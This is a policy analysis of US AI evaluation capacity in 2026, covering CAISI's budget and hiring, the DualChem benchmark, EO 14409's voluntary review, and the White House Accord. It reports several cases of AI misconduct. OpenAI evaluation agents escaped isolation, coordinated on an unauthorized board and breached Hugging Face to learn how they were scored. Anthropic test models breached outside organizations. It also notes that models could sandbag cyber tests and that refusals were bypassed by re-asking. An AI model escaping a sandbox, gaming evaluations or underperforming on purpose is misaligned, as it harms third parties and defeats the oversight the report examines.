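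CAISI's size is harder to establish. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams in Washington and San Francisco but gives no staff numbers. The teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend), and Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But a few dozen people across six teams would be only a handful per team, and a single test like AISI's simulated network attack needs several kinds of specialist.

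### What $84 million would buy

In May 2026 IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. It based the estimate on conversations with people at leading evaluation organizations and a comparison of staffing at bodies such as AISI.

| Item | Yearly cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | $3.5 million | About 10 people to recruit leading researchers, run hackathons and work with DARPA on new methods |
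| Evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | About 70 people to build tests for weapons, cyber and hidden backdoors, and to write standards for matters such as secure data centers |
| Monitoring and testing | $13.7 million | About 39 people to run the tests on American and foreign models, read the transcripts and work with intelligence agencies |
| Sharing findings | $10.2 million | About 29 people to inform industry, help companies respond to incidents and represent the US in standards bodies |
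| Support staff | About $12.7 million | Leadership, operations and briefing staff |
| Overhead | About $6.5 million | An allowance of 10 percent on top of staff costs |
| Contracts and grants | About $7.1 million | Specialized outside help that the center does not need permanently |
| Computing | About $5.7 million | The processing power to run models and tests |

IFP gives the first four amounts and the total. The last four follow from the total and IFP's percentages for overhead, contracts and computing. The numbers of people are the first four amounts divided by IFP's figure of about $350,000 per person, as if those amounts were spent entirely on staff. That figure is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

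The largest item depends on IFP's doubtful assumption that a finished test will run for many years before it needs major updates, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. But in 2026, new models became too capable for AISI's cyber tests soon after it had built them. If that is typical, building tests is a permanent expense.

The computing budget also looks low compared with the public computing available to AISI, and a center that limits the tokens it uses in tests may underestimate how dangerous a model is. IFP finished its work before AISI's July runs, in which agents attacked real targets, and its budget has no separate item for isolating and watching agents during a test. Some costs could be lower than they appear, though, because the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security already employ weapons experts who could help build the tests.

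IFP also priced a limited version of the center at $26 million. This version would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but could hold only two meetings a year with industry and would have little influence on what intelligence agencies collect about foreign AI. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 is similar, at $27 million. The administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

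A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year, less than even the limited version. Obernolte believes the center will need closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported him. In July Kratsios told the same committee that the center “can certainly benefit from more resources.” According to the Associated Press, CAISI was still receiving $10 million a year in November, despite support from both parties and the White House.

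IFP compares $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter jet to show that the sum is modest. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it gave testing the same share of its budget as Britain does. The comparison with Britain is weak, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

The administration could also increase CAISI's funding without Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and IFP considers roughly 70 percent of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

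### Why specialists are hard to hire

Kratsios told the House committee that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington, and CAISI would need special pay authorities to offer its senior researchers more. But pay cannot fully explain CAISI's difficulty recruiting, because AISI has recruited well with a salary limit worth almost exactly the same. CAISI mostly cannot match the computing resources and influence that AISI offers.

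Federal procedures also discourage some applicants. CAISI advertised on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, for a technical specialist on its frontier assessment team. Applicants had two pages to describe their careers and had to show experience in four general skills, including customer service. Research experience counted toward the required qualifications, but degrees did not. New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Someone with a secure and much better-paid job might reasonably hesitate to leave it on these terms.

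CAISI employs only US citizens. This excludes the many AI researchers at American companies and universities who are foreign nationals, even from work that involves no secrets. Citizens who will handle classified material also need a security clearance, which requires an investigation of their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The investigation often takes months, longer than the time between some of this year's model releases.

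Owning shares in an AI company creates another difficulty for CAISI's staff. They must file a confidential report of their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal ethics law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. A tester who owned shares in OpenAI would have to stay away from much of the center's work, whereas a tax official who owns shares in one company can usually leave that company's file to a colleague. The tester would probably have to sell the OpenAI shares, but AI companies often pay researchers partly in stock that is hard to sell quickly and may be rising in value.

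The ethics rules are the best justified of these barriers. A test result can delay a product worth billions of dollars, and few people would trust a result from a tester who could lose money because of it. The government should keep the requirement to sell investments, but it can make selling easier, for example by letting new officials defer the tax on their gains, as it already does in some cases.

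### Ways around the hiring problem

The USAJOBS notice used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. CAISI can extend these appointments to as long as four years, which suits the "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants. Direct hiring is faster but does not raise pay or widen the pool of candidates, and it helps only when there are jobs to fill. According to NIST's careers page, none of the six teams was hiring at the end of September.

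The government could avoid delays over clearances by keeping a reserve of outside experts, vetted in advance and called in when a new model arrives. CAISI took a step in this direction in December 2025, when NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited guest researchers and nonprofit groups to help. But the best-qualified experts would often be employees of the companies being tested, while academics have fewer conflicts of interest but less experience with frontier models. NIST's consortium is a poor substitute for a selected reserve, since NIST announced in 2026 that it would accept qualified new members on a first-come, first-served basis.

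When its workload rises, CAISI can use surge appointments to borrow temporary staff from other agencies and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities and nonprofits. This is a sensible way to get a specialist for a short period, such as a nerve-agent chemist for six weeks. IFP thinks such appointments would not be enough even for the limited version of the center, and new frontier models now arrive so often that CAISI would need the extra staff almost constantly.

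Fellowships attract people earlier in their careers, who have fewer shares to sell and smaller salaries to give up. The applied systems team already takes part in a research program run by the National Academies, with two application rounds a year. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation to support NIST with money from industry and philanthropy, some of which could fund larger fellowship programs. If the foundation accepted money from AI developers, those companies could end up paying the people who test their models.

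A national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department would be a much bigger change. Outside contractors employ the scientists at Los Alamos and most of the Energy Department's other laboratories, so federal pay scales do not apply. A Commerce laboratory run the same way could pay more, own its computers and secure rooms, and keep teams together for years. Its staff would also be harder for the White House to dismiss. But it would take a long time to build, need many years of funding from Congress, and duplicate some of what the Energy Department already has, including supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Its ethics rules would need to be as strict as CAISI's.

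The laboratory could solve more of these problems than any other remedy, but it would not help with the next few generations of models. More money and open positions at CAISI would help sooner, and Congress could still create a laboratory later.

### DualChem: sharing the work with a company

CAISI can also get tests built without hiring anyone, by working with a company that has the capacity to build them. In the autumn of 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing systems for businesses and governments, published DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry, a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as the first result of a joint research agreement announced in February 2025.

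DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. More worryingly, the models' risk ratings often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they had identified that a question might have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

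With 600 questions, the best score is accurate to within about four percentage points, far more precise than a success rate from ten attempts at a network attack. But it measures something narrower. Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, and correct answers are only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would have novices attempt the laboratory work with and without a model.

Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's government relations, said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government wanted, but that analysis and policy decisions must remain with the government. CAISI would still need enough chemists and statisticians to notice a badly designed question or a misleading score, especially if a contractor also worked for the developers whose models it was scoring. Outsiders cannot easily check the test because Scale keeps the questions private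 to prevent models from learning them in training.

### Two directors and an end to public reports

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026. By Thursday, April 23, the White House had pushed him out, according to Washington Post reporting quoted on Slashdot (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. Either way, CAISI lost a director with first-hand knowledge of frontier models. If work at Anthropic disqualifies a candidate, the center has even fewer people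 to choose from.

The department replaced him with Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In June, Fall took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access to its models, which the government had blocked, according to Politico reporting cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. On July 20, the department confirmed to Axios that Fall had resigned but gave no reason (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also run the center on an acting basis.

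Between those two departures, the center stopped publishing. In early June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to halt its public model assessments while they put the new review order into effect. A national security memorandum issued around the same time left CAISI out of its section on AI threats, Hindustan Times reported. In July, the White House omitted CAISI from Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although its parent department, Commerce, takes part.

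On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days and called for rules set by statute. Making CAISI permanent, as Obernolte's bill would, might make it harder to abolish, but officials could still silence the center again unless the law also required publication.

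In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarized in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force.

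### Interference or influence

Some critics who see political interference in these events told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that it could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could serve the public. The removal of Burns and the halt to publication show that the White House has intervened in who leads the center and what the public hears from it, but they don't show that anyone changed a test result.

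It is also unclear whether the interference has favored the industry. The instruction to stop publishing came from officials who wanted security agencies to have more say over new models. OpenAI argued for preserving the center's power, and in August it was asking for more funding for the center. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models.

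Others expect the center to gain influence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff. CAISI's place in the Commerce Department had given it little influence, as the June ban on Anthropic's model suggested. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were the reason for bringing the center's leaders closer to where decisions are made. This motive is plausible, but there was little sign of the benefits by early November. The budget had not grown, and moving three senior people out of such a small organization leaves fewer experienced staff to run the tests.

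The two readings can both be true. Officials could pay more attention to CAISI's findings while Congress, other governments and the companies that run power grids or hospitals learn less about them. Britain's AISI advises ministers and also publishes many of its results, which suggests that a government can do both. Security is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as exactly how a model broke into a system, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a general assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and test.

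The new arrangement is informal, which is a problem under either reading. As late as September 30, NIST's website described the center as reporting directly to the NIST director. If a White House official asked the center's staff to delay or soften a finding, Congress might not know whom to question. A formal transfer to the White House would at least make clear who was responsible.

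## Claude Mythos Preview and the voluntary review of new models

Officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026 while they were setting up a new way for the government to examine AI models before release. The new process was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of June, the president had signed an order inviting developers to submit such models for review. The government had also used export controls against two newer Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

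### What officials knew, and when

Public warnings about AI's hacking ability went back at least to the previous year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described AISI's 2025 test of the first model able to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI internally cut that estimate to 4.7 months. American officials who relied on AISI's published work would have expected progress at little more than half the speed AISI was then measuring.

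Senior officials also seem to have known about Mythos Preview before the public did. Shortly before its release, according to Horizon, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. He and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles also met with Anthropic to discuss how to respond.

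The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the US government defend against the risks. David Sacks, the White House adviser, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon." Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

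OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI ranked both models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Because the two companies had reached a similar level within weeks of each other, a policy aimed at Anthropic alone would have gained very little time.

The White House worked on its response through April and May. Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary arrangement, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting. The cyber staff of the National Security Council, the president's usual body for coordinating security policy, were not central to the work. According to The Cairo Review, reports had emerged by early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

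### Was the government unprepared?

In May the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that the federal government had been “largely unprepared” despite more than a year of warning. IFP cited an interagency task force set up in haste after the release of Mythos, and the bank chiefs' meeting, which it called impromptu. Its strongest evidence was that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still did not have access to the model weeks after the release. CISA helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

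CISA was in poor condition to use it anyway. Horizon reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. The president's June order also supports IFP's claim, because it set deadlines for work that a prepared government would already have done. Issued two months after Mythos appeared, the order gave agencies 30 days to create a system for coordinating software repairs and 60 days to decide how to identify dangerous models.

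Other facts weaken the claim. CAISI had held testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and senior officials were questioning companies before Mythos was released. The NSA was apparently able to use the model in its own operations within about two months. IFP wrote before the reports about the NSA came out. It was also arguing for a much larger CAISI budget, which gave it a reason to stress the government's failures.

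The claim is right about civilian cyber defense and about procedure, since nobody had settled who would examine such a model or decide what to do about it. But it goes too far in including the intelligence agencies. The government seems to have been better prepared to use Mythos against other countries' networks than to protect American hospitals from a similar model.

### How quickly cyber ability grows

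Officials can get a rough idea of how much time they have from measurements of how fast the best models improve and how far freely downloadable models trail behind them.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the speed with time horizons. AISI staff assign each cyber task the time a human expert would need. They timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks and calculate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

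With results for several generations of leading models, AISI fits a curve of steady doubling:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting time horizon, t is the number of months elapsed, and d is the doubling time in months. AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether these results are a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

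The February estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, the independent evaluation group, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.

But the measurement has serious limits for the most capable models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests cannot show how much more it can do. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from these models.

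In other respects the figures may overstate the danger, because the tasks are self-contained exercises and cover only some of the skills needed to attack a defended network.

### What a slow hire costs

The doubling time shows why slow hiring matters. Suppose the government needs six months to recruit a cyber specialist and obtain a security clearance. That is not an official figure, but federal technology hiring has been slow. The Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for limited periods, started in December 2025 and had taken on only 10 people by early June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

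If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in the six months the government takes to fill a post. If a team advertised a post when models could handle one-hour tasks, models could handle tasks of nearly two and a half hours by the time the new hire started.

| Time to fill the post | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
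|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

This does not mean that models become 2.4 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who has access to a model and how well the targets defend themselves. The specialist is still useful after the delay, since someone who can design a one-hour test can probably design a longer one. But a testing team has to hire and build for the models it expects in six months. It also has to allow for the time needed to build the tests after the specialist arrives, which the table leaves out.

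### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models set a second limit on the government's time, because restricting access to Mythos works only until one of them matches it.

AISI estimates how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the older closed model with the most similar test scores and counting the months between their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of two Chinese models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On one of the longer attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

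The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attack run that cost about $85 with either of the Anthropic models cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model tested. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with an Anthropic model. Safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

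AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one because it is based on few of the long simulations. AISI also did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Both figures cover only cyber ability, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

A more important limit is that the open models had caught up only with systems from before Mythos. AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match April's jump. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests that they may take longer. The test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, Kimi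 K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

The lag limits what any review can achieve, because the American government can delay releases by American companies but not downloads of Chinese models. If open-weight developers advance at their own pace, each week of review uses up a week of the period before they catch up. With a lag of four to seven months, a 30-day review would use up 14 to 25 percent of that period, and a 90-day review 43 to 75 percent. These figures would be lower if open-weight developers depend on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), because delaying the closed model's release would then delay them too.

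AISI describes the lag as "preparation time." Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have comparable models. A review is therefore most useful if repairs start before it ends.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a “covered frontier model,” and to set up a voluntary framework for developers who want to show their models to the government.

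Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. If the model meets the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

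Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though many news reports describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the model could reach the public well over 30 days after the government first receives it. A developer could also release a model straight to the public, because the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance.

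The order measures only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own “Mythos moment” soon, according to Horizon, though many experts are skeptical.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. OpenAI and others in the industry had argued that a civilian agency, rather than an intelligence agency, should do the evaluations. An intelligence agency has more cyber specialists and can use secret information about real attacks. But it publishes less, and the NSA has its own use for a model that can break into networks.

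The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competence of the Treasury, and he blamed the choice on earlier cuts at the cyber agencies. CISA would have been the obvious agency for this work, and the Treasury probably got it more because of Bessent's early interest in Mythos than because of his department's expertise.

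### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on May 21. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks phoned him. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the three men argued that this would slow American companies in their competition with China. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that Trump reportedly shared that concern.

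Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable difference between the two versions, the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, considered the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought companies had lost on the points that worried them more. The government would still define which models were covered and help choose who received them first, and the voluntary system could still become mandatory.

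The companies' objection to a long review is reasonable given how fast models improve. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the measured task length grows by about 16 percent in one month and 56 percent in three. A company that waited 90 days could be selling a model that was no longer close to the best. It would also lose revenue and experience with real users during the delay.

The argument about China is weaker. A review before release does not stop a company from training its next model. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is right, an American model released three months late would still be one to four months ahead of the best open Chinese models in cyber ability.

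The case for a longer review depends on how the government would use the time. A capable team with its tests already built can learn a lot about a model in 30 days. It would have more trouble if the model outgrew those tests, as Mythos Preview did with AISI's, or if experts had to read hundreds of long transcripts. Developers also keep changing their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a team that finished early might have to start again.

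Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few technical staff and cannot install dozens of urgent patches in a few weeks, so 90 days would be far more useful to them than 30.

However, the order gives the government access to a model before trusted partners get it. If the government kept a model to itself for 90 days, companies that maintain widely used software would start repairing that software two months later than under a 30-day review. A short government review followed by a longer period for trusted partners would probably protect the public better, and the signed order allows this. The order's main weakness in protecting the public is that companies don't have to take part.

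### The national security memorandum

Three days after the order, on June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on the government's own use of AI. It aimed to put the “most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems” in the hands of soldiers and intelligence officers. Horizon's summary lists tasks for several departments. The Department of War must review its rules on autonomous weapons and change its buying procedures so that it can adopt frontier models faster. The Department of Energy helps plan the computing power that security agencies will need, including new high-security facilities and a place to test AI for national security uses. The director of national intelligence leads the collection of information about foreign AI.

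The memorandum also addresses the shortage of specialists by requiring the government's personnel office to create an “AI National Security Strategic Reserve,” a pool of outside experts whom the government vets in advance. If the reserve works, it could remove much of the six-month wait in the example above.

Together, the two documents give the NSA roles that may conflict. It decides which models the order covers, helps willing companies protect their technology from theft, and belongs to a department that wants to use the best models quickly. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may be slow to recommend anything that would set the model's developer back. It might also welcome a long period in which few others have the model.

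### Why Anthropic took Fable 5 offline

The government intervened in a release ten days after the order, long before the voluntary framework was ready. In June Anthropic had launched a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, for selected users. On June 12 the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, perhaps because it could not be sure which users were foreign.

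The order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department had used mainly to restrict foreign access to chips and the machines that make them. Horizon notes that this time the department restricted access to a particular model. Officials therefore didn't need new power from Congress or authority from the June 2 order.

According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Because the two versions shared an underlying model, a reliable bypass could have given any Fable user much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for selected organizations. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government published no evidence. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said that almost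 nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute while the evidence remains secret. But AISI's testers had found ways around every system they had tried, so a bypass alone was not a sensible reason to withdraw the model. Officials needed to know how much skill the bypass took, how often it worked and what it let a user do. Answering those questions is a testing team's job, but CAISI's tests reportedly had little influence on the decision.

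On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers, whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit and that this kind of process should not become “the long-term default.” Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government “picking the customers.”

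Lawfare reported in July that both restrictions had ended at the end of June, but OpenAI apparently had to wait longer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. By then the limited release had lasted 12 days, far less than the 90 days companies had feared, though nobody had told OpenAI at the start when it would end.

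### The review since August

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

The largest review to become public since then covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model with a “critical” level of cyber ability. Altman confirmed that the administration had examined it before release and called the process productive. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying that the review was not mandatory, “but we of course did it.” His account shows that a leading developer will take part, but not what officials tested or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

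The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is voluntary in name only because, after the export controls on Anthropic, every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It warns that without published rules, a president could approve a favored company's model and hold back a rival's.

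Defenders of the administration can correctly point out that the June 2 order plainly rules out licensing and that the export controls came from a separate, existing power, but a company deciding whether to submit a model has to consider everything the government might do. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful with a much stronger model. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches.

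Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from across the political spectrum had asked the White House to publish the secret framework. The large companies had read it, but open-source developers had largely been left out. A company that knows the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, while a smaller rival may not learn about a requirement until an official contacts it.

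Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because developers who knew them could train models to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. That reason applies much less to the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a company can object. The June 2 order classifies only the measuring process and has no provision for keeping the framework secret.

Attempts to force publication have failed so far. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists has asked for more than publication. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI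 Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on “institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence.”

Foreign governments cannot base plans on the framework either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other countries' testers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, but his question about sharing does not depend on his view of licensing. If the White House's reported request to keep new models from Britain's AISI follows from the framework, Britain can expect the same delay with every major American model, but if officials made the request separately, British diplomats may be able to negotiate each time.

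## The White House Accord: company controls and outside auditors

The government's voluntary review covers a model shortly before its release, but not how the company runs its own tests. Several of the worst AI incidents of summer 2026 began in such tests. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to maintain strong internal controls and let outside auditors check them.

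### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers to download. The company disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a cyber evaluation that should have kept them isolated.

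The victim therefore publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to itself. A government that relied on OpenAI to report the incident could not have learned of the company's role until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and all three published reports on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

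Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on July 30. The tests were misconfigured, and the earliest took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

When AISI's test agents attacked real targets in late July, its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack.

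Officials had designed the June review around what criminals or foreign spies might do with a powerful model. The July failures were poor isolation and slow detection, rather than theft or misuse of the models. Usually only the organization running a test can fix its isolation and detection.

### A one-page promise

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump signed it on September 29 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

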